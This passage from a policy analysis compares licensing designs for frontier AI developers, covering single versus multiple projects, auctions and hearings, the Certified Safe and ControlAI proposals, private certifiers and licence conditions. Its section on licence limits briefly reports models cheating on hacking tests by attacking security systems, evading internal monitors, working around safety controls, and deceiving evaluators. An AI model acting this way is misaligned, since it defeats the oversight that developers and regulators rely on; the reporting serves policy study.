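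Their best guess was that centralising would do more harm than good, but they were more confident that nobody should be sure it would be beneficial. One reason was that they put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%, which they said was lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a lot of concentrated power in return for a longer pause.

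The Forethought note's other main reason for preferring several projects was that the government could probably regulate the worst effects of racing between Western projects. The note therefore compares a single project with a few well-regulated ones, not with an uncontrolled race. It accepts that good regulation is hard in such a new field and that this assumption could be wrong. Gan's model gives the assumption some theoretical support, since a common rule on pace for three laboratories reduced the danger far more than removing one of them did. But neither the model nor the note is evidence that a real regulator could enforce such a rule.

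### One approved company or several

A single developer could belong to investors instead of a government. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposed that investor-owned companies should build AGI under rules set by their host government. People and governments around the world could buy shares, so more of them would benefit from the companies' success and fewer would want to sabotage it.

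Bostrom called the version with one leading company OGI-1 and the version with several OGI-N. In his example of OGI-1, the United States helps a company called AGI Corp get far ahead. The government might subsidise the company, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips, and waive antitrust enforcement so that AGI Corp could buy those competitors. It could also ban unlicensed AGI development and license only AGI Corp. OGI-N leaves out this special help and is much closer to the present industry.

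One licensing law could therefore produce either version, depending on how many licences the government issued. Bostrom's paper "remains agnostic" on which to choose, both in its first version and in version 1.11, from August 2025. He thought the answer depends on what kind of technology AGI is. If it is like earlier general-purpose technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. But if it could escape human control, the leading developer may need time to stop and add safeguards, which it won't have if a less careful company is close behind.

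He also identified a problem with having several companies. If one refuses to develop a product that it thinks would harm society, a rival could "fill the gap" and take the profit. Anyone who wants the leading developer to have real influence over how people use AGI therefore has a reason to prefer one company, or at least very few.

Licensing can partly solve this problem, because the regulator can forbid every licence holder to sell the product. This works for dangers the regulator already knows about, such as help with making biological weapons. It works less well when one developer notices a danger first and has to persuade the regulator while its competitors are already selling the product. A monopoly could hold the product back itself, but it could also wrongly hold back something useful, and customers would have no other supplier.

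Wide ownership doesn't remove the concern about power either. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, a summary of the debate, rates the concentration of power as low for OGI-1 and very low for OGI-N, although many of its ratings are its authors' own judgements. The rating for OGI-1 seems too low, because millions of people could own shares in AGI Corp and receive its profits while a few managers controlled the only advanced AI in the country. Bostrom's own illustration includes shares with 1,000 votes each, which the founders might hold.

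### Would a single project end the race?

Rivalry might continue inside a single project. Hadshar and Davidson noted that its teams could race each other, and MacAskill's version of such a project might include several companies competing for the next contract. Hastings-Woodhouse recommended a separate team for each approach to safety research, because nobody yet knows which will work.

Rivalry between teams within one project is probably much less dangerous than competition between companies. A losing team still belongs to the project that succeeds, so it has less to fear from another team's success. In the 2013 race model's terms, enmity is low. The project's leaders can also order every team to stop. Ambitious researchers might still hide bad test results to keep their budgets. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a risk-monitoring team, separate from the people managing the risks, to estimate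 the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint in development. Such a team might make bad results harder to hide.

Foreign competition is a much bigger problem for the single project. In general, the further ahead the United States is, the more it can slow down when AI becomes most dangerous. Combining the computing power of all Western developers might extend its lead. But Hadshar and Davidson thought China might respond by combining its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow the Western project. Hadshar and Davidson could not tell which effects would be larger, but guessed that racing between the two countries would get worse.

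A project created to beat China could give the United States a longer lead but make it less willing to use that lead to pause. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 2024 report by a US government commission on China that called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to racing to AGI. If Congress had funded such a project to beat China, its leaders would find it politically difficult to pause while China was catching up.

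An international project might provoke less hostility. Under MacAskill's proposal, countries that agreed not to train frontier models would be offered a share of the profits, access to models and promises to respect their sovereignty. Other countries would be shut out of trade in AI. China could join, but not as a founder. It seems very unlikely to give up its own developers for a project in which the United States had 52% of the votes, unless it had become very afraid of the technology. The original Intelsat did not have a monopoly either. Bostrom recounts that the Soviet Union set up a rival network, Intersputnik, and that several countries launched national or regional satellites.

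Licensing several developers wouldn't solve the problem of foreign developers. An American regulator has no power over a laboratory in Beijing, and a strict limit on pace would shorten the American lead whether it applied to one developer or five. The same export controls and rhetoric could accompany one licence or several, though licensing several companies may look less like preparation for a confrontation.

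A single project would also not necessarily protect models better from theft. Hadshar and Davidson noted that some weak points, such as separate security systems, multiply with the number of projects, while others, such as staff and buildings, depend on total size. A very large single project could have more weak points than several small ones, and it would be a more tempting target. They concluded that centralising would be more likely to stop ordinary criminals from stealing models than to stop China, which has the skill and would have a stronger motive. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies.

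### Would several licence holders check each other?

Hadshar and Davidson's case for several projects assumes that the projects would be reasonably independent. But all licence holders would depend on the same government, and the Forethought note offers only arguments, not data, on how independent the projects would be.

A company might expose a competitor's misconduct, since it would have the expertise to do so and might gain customers if the competitor lost its licence. As an illustration, if four companies each had an independent 20% chance of discovering and reporting a hidden loyalty in a particular rival's model, the chance that at least one would report it would be 59%. But if all four are afraid of embarrassing the regulator, they may all keep quiet, and having four of them would add little.

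Narrow licences could weaken this check further. A company licensed to serve only hospitals has less to gain if a company that serves software firms fails, and less reason to study its products. Companies also can't test systems that their competitors use only internally, unless the law gives them or an independent evaluator access.

Companies may or may not resist a government that wants to misuse AI. In the online comments on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom described his model as having a "dual veto", because a plan would need the support of both the company and the government, whereas a plan in a state-run project would need only the government's.

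A company's power to block an improper government order is weaker when there are several companies, because the government needs only one of them to agree. If each of five companies independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is only about 33%. Bostrom worried that a rival would fill the gap a company left in the market, but a rival could just as easily do what another company had refused to do for the government. However, the companies that refused would still have advanced AI of their own, which Congress, the courts or the press might use to resist. If there were only one company and it gave in, they would have nothing comparable.

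Private ownership and several suppliers don't guarantee that companies will be independent of the government. The US government usually owns no stake in defence firms such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing, but Bostrom explains that it has great influence over them as their main customer. It also issues security clearances, controls what they may share with foreigners, places staff in their plants, and can require them to put its orders first. The companies protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across important political districts. These tactics may preserve their profits, but they also bring the companies closer to the officials who supervise them.

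AI developers currently have many private customers, so they are probably less dependent on the government than arms makers are. A licensing law would reduce that difference, because a developer that lost its licence would also lose its private customers.

### What limited licences would have to achieve

To do better than a single project, a licensing authority would need to be able to stop every licence holder at once. That would allow the kind of pause MacAskill wants without giving one organisation a monopoly. The authority would also need to limit the pace of development, because limits on scope might not stop a race to train the underlying model. It would have to require equally strong security at every company too. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that developers may be unable to keep their weights safe from foreign states without government help, so the authority would probably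 have to provide some of that security itself.

Limiting each company's licence would be better than giving several companies broad licences only if the limits reduced racing or concentrated power enough to justify what customers lose. If three companies each had one market to themselves, the authority would have replaced one large monopoly with three smaller ones. It could instead divide hospitals, software firms and public research so that each company served two of the three. Every customer would then have two possible suppliers, and no company would serve everyone. Because the companies would still compete for customers, some of the pressure to hurry would remain.

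The authority would also have to watch what developers do with systems they don't sell. A company with a small protected market has less reason to release its best model, and might use it internally to develop a better one. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, proposes that every frontier developer devote at least 75% of its computing power to serving users. It cites an estimate that they now use less than 40% this way. But a fixed percentage is a fairly weak limit, because a developer that now keeps 60% of its computing power for itself could meet the target without cutting internal work once its total had grown 2.4 times.

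Finally, companies would need to be able to refuse the government without losing their licences. The law could let the government withdraw a licence only if the holder breaches its conditions, and let the holder appeal to a court. Narrow licences make this protection more important, because an official could punish a company by letting a more obedient rival into its market, without having to shut the company down.

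## Who gets a licence, and how many are issued?

Some admission rules would make it easier for an official to favour an obedient company. If the law entitles every developer that meets a published standard to a licence, the official needs a reason to refuse one. If the law creates only three licences, someone has to choose among the applicants and can more easily hide a bad reason for the choice. What the government licenses also matters, because it determines how often a developer has to reapply.

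### Company, model, training run or data centre

A licensed company could train and release one model after another, as long as it kept to the licence's conditions. The government could instead require the company to get a licence for each model, or before each training run. A licence for a computing facility would go to the data centre's operator, which may be a cloud company rather than the developer.

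*Certified Safe* (2024), a policy report, sets out an unusually detailed process for approving individual models. It argues that rules for particular products would not cover model theft or internal deployment. The process applies to any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level that no model was known to have passed when the report appeared.

Figures in *Certified Safe* suggest that such a threshold would quickly become outdated. The computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Together, these trends would cut the cost of a given capability about 256-fold over four years. A model that cost $150 million in 2024 would cost around $600,000 in 2028, close to the $1 million forecast the report cites. The regulator would want to raise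 the threshold to keep its workload manageable, but also to lower it to cover cheap, dangerous models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regular updates would solve the problem. Their main example is a California bill, SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of at least $100 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model was almost certainly below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Models of this kind also do better when given more time to work on an answer, so a model could become more capable after approval even if nobody changed it.

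The computing power that went into a model would also be hard to measure. Training runs often fail, and the developer restarts them from a saved version. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count the computing power wasted in failed runs and the power used to generate artificial training data. If a model kept learning after its release, its training would have no clear end. Developers would have a reason to stay just under the threshold, and regulators would have to audit them to check whether they had.

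Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore choose which companies to cover, for example by their annual spending on AI research. They counted five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025. Rules for companies can also reach conduct unrelated to any particular model, such as how a firm protects its secret algorithms or watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. US law often regulates financial firms and insurers this way because their risky products change quickly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that developers already update their models almost every week, so a regulator that had to license each version could not keep up.

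Licensing by company has its own problems, though. Annual spending, like computing power, is only a rough guide to danger. If the cost forecast above is right, a small firm could soon build a model that only the largest companies could build in 2024, while spending far too little to need a licence. A large developer might divide its work among affiliates to stay under the threshold, so the law would have to count spending across the whole corporate group. A careful company can also still build a dangerous model, and a company licence alone would not give the regulator an occasion to examine that model before release.

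Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements could apply to individual models, as long as those requirements fit into rules for the whole company. Their argument is about whom the law should cover, and they take no position on how strict its requirements should be.

Licensing data centres would help the regulator find developers who never apply. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short proposal from ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, would require a licence for any facility that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. The operator would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are.

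This limit is very low. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach it, and would cost roughly $3 million at the price given in *Certified Safe*. Those chips would have to run continuously for more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which ControlAI would require a licence for training. A low limit makes it harder to spread a training run over many small data centres, but it would probably also cover universities and ordinary businesses that have no plans to build a frontier model. A US reporting rule from 2023, since rescinded, set a limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁰ operations a second.

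A government could combine these units by licensing the company, which would carry the general duties and any limits on scope, and also requiring approval for each major new model. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly certifies an aircraft's design separately from the factory that builds it.

### Open admission or a fixed number

Under open admission, every applicant that meets the standard gets a licence. Neither *Certified Safe* nor ControlAI proposes limiting how many licences are issued. A new company can enter once it has the money and the evidence that it meets the standard, although the cost of producing that evidence may keep small firms out.

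The regulator has little control over how many applications arrive. *Certified Safe* expects few, because a single frontier model might cost $1 billion to train by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032. The number will stay low only if the licensing threshold rises along with the frontier. The regulator may also struggle to hire enough experts. *Certified Safe* notes that only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government, while the FAA employs more than 1,400 people to certify aircraft.

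A fixed number of licences would make the regulator's work more predictable and let inspectors get to know each developer well. But a newcomer, even one with better safety than any licence holder, would have to wait for a vacancy or buy a company that already had a licence. If there are still five to ten American developers at the frontier, a limit of three would also force several of them to stop. Limiting the number of companies would not limit how many models they train or how quickly, so the regulator would still need a separate rule on pace.

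Under open admission, developers have little reason to race for a licence, because one company's success doesn't reduce another's chances. They would still hurry to get their products approved first. If the number of licences is limited, developers compete for the licences themselves, and the effect on safety depends on how the authority awards them. Awarding them to the first qualified applicants would be particularly bad, because it would reward whoever finished an application fastest.

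An auction would sell each licence to the highest bidder. It is quick, raises public money, and gives officials little room to favour their friends. However, it can also favour developers that spend less on safety, because companies bid according to the profit they expect. Suppose two developers each expect a licence to bring in $20 billion before safety costs. If one plans to spend $5 billion on safety and the other $1 billion, the first can bid up to $15 billion and the second can outbid it with up to $19 billion. The authority could prevent this by setting strict safety conditions before the auction. If both developers had to spend $5 billion, neither could outbid the other by cutting safety spending. Even then, an auction would favour companies with rich backers.

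In a comparative hearing, the authority compares the applicants' plans and picks those it thinks will serve the public best. It could consider security, independence from other licence holders and many other things that a price leaves out. Hearings take a lot of work and give the authority a lot of discretion, so losing applicants would often have grounds to sue. The process may also be expensive for the companies.

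In a simple model of a hearing, each applicant's chance of winning equals its share of the applicants' total spending on lawyers, lobbyists and evidence. If *n* identical companies compete for one licence worth *V*, each will spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² in equilibrium. With five companies and a licence worth $10 billion, that is $1.6 billion each, or $8 billion in total. Some of the money might pay for useful safety research, but the companies would spend it on whatever persuaded the authority.

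The authority could instead award licences on merit, using a published scoring system. If merit meant having the most capable model by a certain date, the licence would give developers another reason to race. Also scoring them on safety could counter that incentive.

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the team with the highest score for skill minus safety wins, gives a rough idea of how much crediting safety in licence awards might help. Suppose a single licence decides who may build the AI, and the authority adds a credit, *w*, to a team's score for each unit of safety. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount, ε, then raises its score by only (1 − *w*)ε, so the equilibrium safety level rises from μ/(*ne*) to μ/(*ne*(1 − *w*)). With five teams (*n* = 5), maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, a credit of 0.5 raises safety from 0.2 to 0.4, and a credit of 0.8 raises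 it to 1.

The licensing authority can't observe safety directly, so it would have to score applicants on their test results and documents. Applicants would work hard to improve those whether or not their models became any safer.

Open admission therefore looks like the better starting point if the aim is safety. The authority can set the same minimum standard without having to design a contest well. A limit on numbers makes more sense if the authority can properly supervise only a few developers. In that case, licences should probably last for a fixed term so that newcomers can compete for them.

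### An application, step by step

*Certified Safe* bases much of its process on how the FAA certifies new aircraft designs. Its regulator is an imaginary "Federal AI Administration".

The developer talks to the regulator informally and then reports how much computing power it plans to use. If the figure is above the threshold, the model enters the process. The regulator may also include a model slightly below the threshold, or one with an unusual design. For most projects, a board of senior inspectors and independent machine-learning experts then takes charge.

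Next, the developer applies for permission to train. It has to describe the model's design, the training data and where it expects to deploy the model. It also sets out a timetable, its safety measures and the security of the data centres it will use. It predicts how well the model will score on tests at various points during training, with a margin of error for each prediction.

The developer's capability predictions determine how strict the precautions must be. The developer has good reasons to make them accurate, because overestimating capability means paying for unnecessary safeguards, and underestimating it may lead the board to interrupt the training.

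Once training starts, inspectors compare the model's scores with the predictions. If the scores fall outside the margins, the developer must revise its later predictions and may have to improve its security. If the model matches the best existing systems a third of the way through training, and the developer expects it to improve much further, the board could order a pause.

The regulator draws up a certification basis, which lists every requirement the model must meet before deployment, and the developer plans a test for each one. In aviation these requirements can be very specific. For example, an airliner's emergency lights must keep working for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also adds conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. For an AI model that could use the internet on its own, the regulator might add a condition that the model reliably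 obeys the instructions websites give to automated visitors.

After training, the developer runs the tests and submits the results, along with a safety case for any requirement that a single test can't settle. The regulator gets full access to the model. It repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones, and can run its own private tests.

If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, ask to deploy the model in fewer settings, or alter the model, which requires repeating a large sample of the earlier tests. Developers may prefer to ask for fewer settings, because the same model can then pass without meeting the requirement it failed.

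Narrow licences could arise without any plan to divide up the market. A developer that could show its model was safe for trained hospital staff, but not for the general public, might apply to serve only hospitals. The first developer would have no exclusive right to serve them, because a rival with similar evidence could apply for the same licence.

If the board approves the model, it issues a document that lists the permitted conditions of use, and any other deployment is illegal. The developer must keep testing the model, report incidents and accept inspections. The regulator can fine the developer, or suspend or withdraw its approval. *Certified Safe* describes regular renewal as unnecessary because newer models replace old ones so quickly. This is reasonable for a model but much less so for a company, which might hold its licence for decades while its managers and owners change.

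Slow review may be a bigger difficulty. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cut its median review time for new drugs from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, but no AI developer's lead lasts longer than a year, according to the report. *Certified Safe* proposes saving time by planning the tests during training and checking results as they arrive. It still describes the delay to American developers as one of the hardest problems with its proposal.

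### How ControlAI's scheme differs

ControlAI proposes turning the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up into independent regulators. These regulators would issue separate licences for training, for computing facilities and for applications built on a licensed model, instead of taking one model through a series of approvals.

| | *Certified Safe* | ControlAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
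| Threshold for training | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Data centres | Security checks on sites used for covered models | A licence for every site above 10¹⁷ operations a second |
| Applications built on a model | Outside the process | A licence, automatic if capabilities don't rise significantly |
| Banned capabilities | None listed | Several, at any size of model |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, withdrawal | Loss of licences, deletion of the system, prosecution |
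| Renewal | Not regularly | Not specified |

The application licence partly addresses the objection that a model's abilities depend on the software around it, because another company would need permission to add software that made a licensed model much more capable. But ControlAI does not explain who would decide whether an upgrade was significant. If applicants decided this themselves, many would probably conclude that their upgrades were minor.

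The bans are a more important difference. Under *Certified Safe*, a developer can in principle get approval for any capability with good enough evidence. ControlAI would forbid AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, whatever the evidence. It would also forbid any system without a safety case and ban AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. That last ban would affect developers immediately. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that frontier developers were already trying hard to automate large parts of their own research.

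A regulator may also need to act faster than it can withdraw a licence. ControlAI's safety board could order a developer to shut down a model. *A Narrow Path*, another plan, would let the authorities call on a developer or its computing supplier to do so in an emergency. One reader commented on the post announcing that plan, worried that companies would hesitate because a shutdown would cost them a lot of money. The reader suggested that the regulator control the shutdown switch itself, and that companies could sue for damages if it used the switch needlessly. This would be quicker, but would also give the regulator a powerful way to threaten a company.

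### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Both designs expect developers to demonstrate that a model is safe. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell wrote in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that AI is a poor match for the "large samples and well-defined risks" that approval depends on. *Certified Safe* quotes this passage.

Nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much harm a frontier model is likely to cause. For drugs, by contrast, the FDA can draw on trials with thousands of patients and more than a century of experience with drugs that harmed people. Statisticians can often use these records to estimate how likely a new drug is to cause heart problems. The FAA can require that a commercial space launch have no more than 0.0001 expected casualties.

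Carpenter and Ezell also warned that a regulator may write its standards on the assumption that future accidents will be no worse than past ones. Developers may falsify their results, and there might be too many firms to supervise. But they noted that approval has the advantage of giving drug companies a strong reason to behave well towards the regulator that will judge their next application, because they earn more from new products than old ones. *Certified Safe* points out that AI developers replace their models even faster, so they should have a similar reason.

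*Certified Safe* replies that the high cost of frontier models will keep the number of firms small, and that the regulator can catch some fraud by repeating tests. On the lack of data, it suggests the regulator may not need precise probabilities. The regulator could instead require developers to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, provided the remaining risk is below a level everyone would consider unacceptable. Developers could also make up for the missing years of experience by observing a model many times in a secure test environment.

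This is only a partial answer, because thousands of tests would show only how a model behaves when somebody tests it, and the report cites experiments in which chatbots deceived their evaluators. It also admits that nobody yet knows how to specify requirements that would together make a model safe, or how to prove that a model meets each one. If the regulator can't rely on numbers, it has to rely more on judgement, which is harder for a rejected applicant to challenge.

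*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers how specific a regulator's requirements for frontier AI developers should be. A specific rule might require a particular test, while a principle might require only that systems be safe and secure. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they go out of date and can encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, because the risks are poorly understood and developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. The regulator would watch closely how each developer applied the principles, build its own expertise, and move towards rules over time.

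Requiring only that systems be safe and secure seems sensible for safety, but it makes a limit on the number of licences riskier. An authority that has to reject some qualified applicants can use such a broad standard to justify almost any choice. If every qualified applicant gets a licence, a rejected developer can at least point to a rival that was licensed on similar evidence.

### Private bodies as certifiers

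A government could also authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers that choose to take part, as Ball proposes. To be certified, a developer would have to meet a higher standard of care than usual. In return, people harmed when a customer misused its AI could not sue the developer for damages under tort law (the law on compensation for wrongful harm).

A certifier might check that a developer had tested its model's safeguards against users who try to get around them, or that it monitored for illegal requests. Certifiers could compete on cost, technical standards and how they check compliance. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and he considers multiple certifiers essential because nobody yet knows which approach is best.

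To turn this voluntary scheme into a licensing system, the law would have to require developers to hold a certificate from one of the authorised bodies. No single official could then easily block a developer, since the developer could apply to another body.

Unfortunately, a developer that was genuinely unsafe could do the same. If developers pay the certifiers, a strict certifier may lose business to a lenient one. The problem is worse when certifiers have few customers. If five developers were divided among three certifiers, a certifier with two clients could lose half its income by refusing one of them.

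Ball's framework includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom". The government would authorise and oversee each private certifier. The legal protection would also cover only misuse by customers, so a certified developer could still face claims over other harms and would have some reason to be careful even if its certifier was not.

A government could go further by re-examining some certified developers itself and withdrawing the authority of any certifier that had ignored serious faults. It could also cancel the legal protection of every developer that certifier had approved, which would give developers a reason to avoid certifiers with a bad reputation. Paying certifiers from a common levy and assigning developers to them at random would remove most of the incentive to be lenient, but also most of the competition that Ball wants.

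*Certified Safe* is sceptical of private regulators in general. It doubts that a few developers, with no more than a few new models a year, could support a market in regulation. Private regulators might not share what they learned with each other, and their knowledge could be lost if they went out of business. They would also need access to the models themselves, which may be too valuable to entrust to small firms. Ball, by contrast, expects a private body to help developers share safety information that antitrust law might otherwise stop them from exchanging. Both could be right, because a certifier might share information among its own clients but withhold it from rival certifiers.

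The security objection is probably the hardest to answer. Certifiers could at least test models on the developer's secure premises, and the government could keep the final decision on the most dangerous models.

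## What can a licence forbid its holder to do?

A regulator could use a licence to limit what a developer trains, how its own staff use the resulting model, or whom it sells to. Some limits would reduce the value of being first, and so ease the pressure to race. Others would set a minimum level of safety for every holder, or would stop customers from misusing a finished model but leave the pressure to race unchanged.

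The sample conditions in this table are invented, although several resemble rules that developers already set for themselves.

| Limit on | Sample condition | Harm it targets | Main effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Get approval before training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, and stop if it becomes able to carry out cyberattacks alone | A model too dangerous for anyone to hold | Reduces the gain from being first, if no holder may go further |
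| AI research by AI | Have a human researcher approve every experiment that an AI system designs | Progress too fast for people to check | Reduces the gain from being first |
| Internal deployment | Keep staff from using a new model until it passes the regulator's safety tests | Sabotage or escape inside the company | Sets a safety minimum |
| Dangerous uses | Block help with biological weapons and computer break-ins | Attacks by customers | Controls misuse |
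| Customers | Sell the least restricted version only to organisations whose identity and work you have checked | Attacks by strangers | Controls misuse |
| Markets | Sell to hospitals and nobody else | One company's control over many industries | May reduce the gain from being first |
| Model weights | Do not publish or sell the weights without approval | Copies that nobody can recall | Controls misuse |
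| Pace of releases | Wait six months between major releases | Changes too quick for testers and the public | Reduces the gain from being first, if the rule also covers internal use |

### Limits on building and using the model

A limit on training can be based on computing power, on what the model can do, or on both. MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought uses both. Training above 10²⁷ operations would need approval, and it could go ahead only if inspectors found that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research to a meaningful extent. The international body could change the computing threshold as algorithms became more efficient.

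A limit on capability addresses the danger more directly, but a developer may not know that its model has crossed the line until training is well under way. The condition would therefore have to require a response, such as stopping training, securing the weights and telling the regulator within a day. It would also have to define the capability precisely enough to test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives such a definition for cyberattacks. A model reaches the company's "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra, its leading model in September 2026, had reached this level, and released it with stronger safeguards. A regulator could use the same definition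 to refuse to allow a model's release.

If a ceiling applied to every licence holder, developers would still hurry to reach it, but the first to do so would have to wait while the others caught up. If the ceiling limited only computing power, developers would keep competing to get more capability out of the same number of operations, so it would also need to include a test of capability.

AI systems that help build their successors are a particular worry, because they can make a developer's lead grow by itself. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that this may be the most important safety problem of the coming decade, and that policymakers cannot reliably measure progress towards it. ControlAI's proposed ban seems to rule out even partial help of this kind. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Mythos 5.1 meaningfully speeds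 up AI research in many circumstances, though it does not seem close to replacing the company's senior researchers.

A regulator that wanted to let AI help with research but not automate it would have to tell the two apart. METR, which tests AI models, considered a similar question before Mythos 5.1 was released. It looked at the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, sent Anthropic a questionnaire, interviewed an employee and ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but would noticeably speed up researchers. Much of this evidence came from Anthropic, and METR said it was not checking compliance with any particular threshold. A licensing authority would need better evidence, because a company that might lose the right to use its model for research has a motive to understate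 what the model can do.

A cruder rule might be easier to check. The regulator could cap the computing power AI systems use for experiments no human has approved, or require a named researcher to sign off every experiment. Sign-off would provide little oversight if one person had to approve hundreds a day.

Limits on internal deployment address harm a model might do inside the company before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, for Astra and similar models, the company introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. A licence could require every holder to run such an evaluation and give the regulator a say in what counts as passing. The condition would have to exempt work in an isolated test environment, because testing a model requires running it.

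One of OpenAI's tests gives an idea of what a regulator might require. The company gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. According to OpenAI, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

A licence would have to require precautions after approval too, because a good test result does not guarantee that a system is safe. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Anthropic, while monitoring internal use, found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls to finish a user's task, though in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. ControlAI's proposal would let the regulator stop a system from reaching outside networks even if someone had authorised the access.

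These duties mainly set a minimum standard for safety. They also delay when the leader can use a new model to speed up its own research, which slightly reduces the value of being first.

### Limits on selling and releasing it

Bans on weapons work and cyberattacks are probably the least controversial limits, but they do very little to discourage racing. Suppose being first is worth $100 billion to a developer, including $2 billion from customers who want to break into computers. A perfectly enforced ban would still leave a prize of $98 billion. Each developer would need some time to build the safeguards, but finishing first would matter nearly as much as before.

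The government might also want an exception for itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government is among the small group of testers with full access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities.

Restricting who may buy a model has the same weakness, and could even increase the reward for being first. The first company with a model powerful enough to need restrictions can sign up banks and power companies before its rivals have anything comparable to offer. Fortune also reports that OpenAI sees sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of income.

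A line-of-business restriction bars a company from named markets, which affects its income more directly. Suppose a developer sells access to its model to every accounting firm in the country. It could start its own accounting business, charge its new competitors more for the model, and take their customers. A ban on entering accounting would prevent this, but it would reduce racing only if the leading developer had expected to win much of that market.

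Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights. People who download them can remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers, so limits on customers and uses would no longer work. MacAskill's treaty for Forethought therefore makes the release of weights a major decision, like deployment. But a ban on sharing weights also protects the leader, because its rivals can't catch up by adapting a published model. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the leader sell weaker models' weights to its rivals, which would help them catch up. A regulator could partly reconcile the ban with such sales by allowing them only between licence holders with equally strong security.

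A limit on how often a developer can release models would have a large effect at the current pace. Anthropic gave a few organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and followed them with version 5.1 of each on 1 September. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* announces another version. If the limited April release counted, a required six-month gap between releases would have ruled out both the June and the September models. The regulator would have to decide whether a change from 5 to 5.1 is a major release. OpenAI's blueprint raises the same problem. It calls for clear thresholds for when a later version needs another government evaluation but does not specify them.

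If the rule covered only releases, developers could keep training and use the better models themselves, and the public would know less and less about what models the companies had. In Gan's model, a common rule on pace reduced the danger by slowing research, and a licence condition would have to slow research too. OpenAI argues that decisions about the pace of AI belong to democratic processes rather than to any one company, but its blueprint gives the government's evaluators no power to delay a release. Congress would have to create that power separately.

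### The same limits for everyone, or a field for each

A regulator could write the same conditions into every licence. Customers could then choose among the holders, and no company could complain that its rivals had an easier licence. The regulator could instead give each holder exclusive permission to work in a different field. Dividing the fields is meant to reduce enmity, in the race model's sense, but customers in each field would have only one supplier and would probably pay more.

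Three hypothetical developers, A, B and C, have equally good models. Customers spend $60 billion a year on these models, split equally among hospitals, software firms and public laboratories. Each developer therefore earns $10 billion every six months, whether all three share every market equally or each has one to itself. Then A finishes a better model, which B and C will need six months to match. A's buyers are willing to pay 10% more than before.

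Under identical licences that forbid only weapons work and cyberattacks, A can sell the new model to everybody. Suppose it holds two-thirds of the market until its rivals catch up. Its income over the six months rises from $10 billion to $22 billion, and B and C each lose $5 billion. B can start winning customers back a week sooner if it skips a week of testing, and the limits on use do nothing to reduce this pressure to cut testing.

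Now suppose A may serve only hospitals, B only software firms and C only public laboratories. A sells its new model to the hospitals, which were already its customers. It earns $11 billion instead of $10 billion, and B and C lose nothing. The commercial reward for the six-month lead falls from $12 billion to $1 billion.

But software firms and public laboratories have to wait six months for a model as good as the one hospitals already have. They may well ask the government to let A sell to them. If B expects the government to agree, or to give B's field to the leader when the licences come up for renewal, B has a reason to race again.

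Neither design stops A from using the new model in its own research. Suppose the model doubles A's research speed. While B and C spend six months matching the model, A does what would previously have taken twelve months, so its lead grows from six months' work to twelve. The choice of fields could also affect this lead. B may advance faster than C because it learns from software firms how people use AI for programming, which is a large part of AI research.

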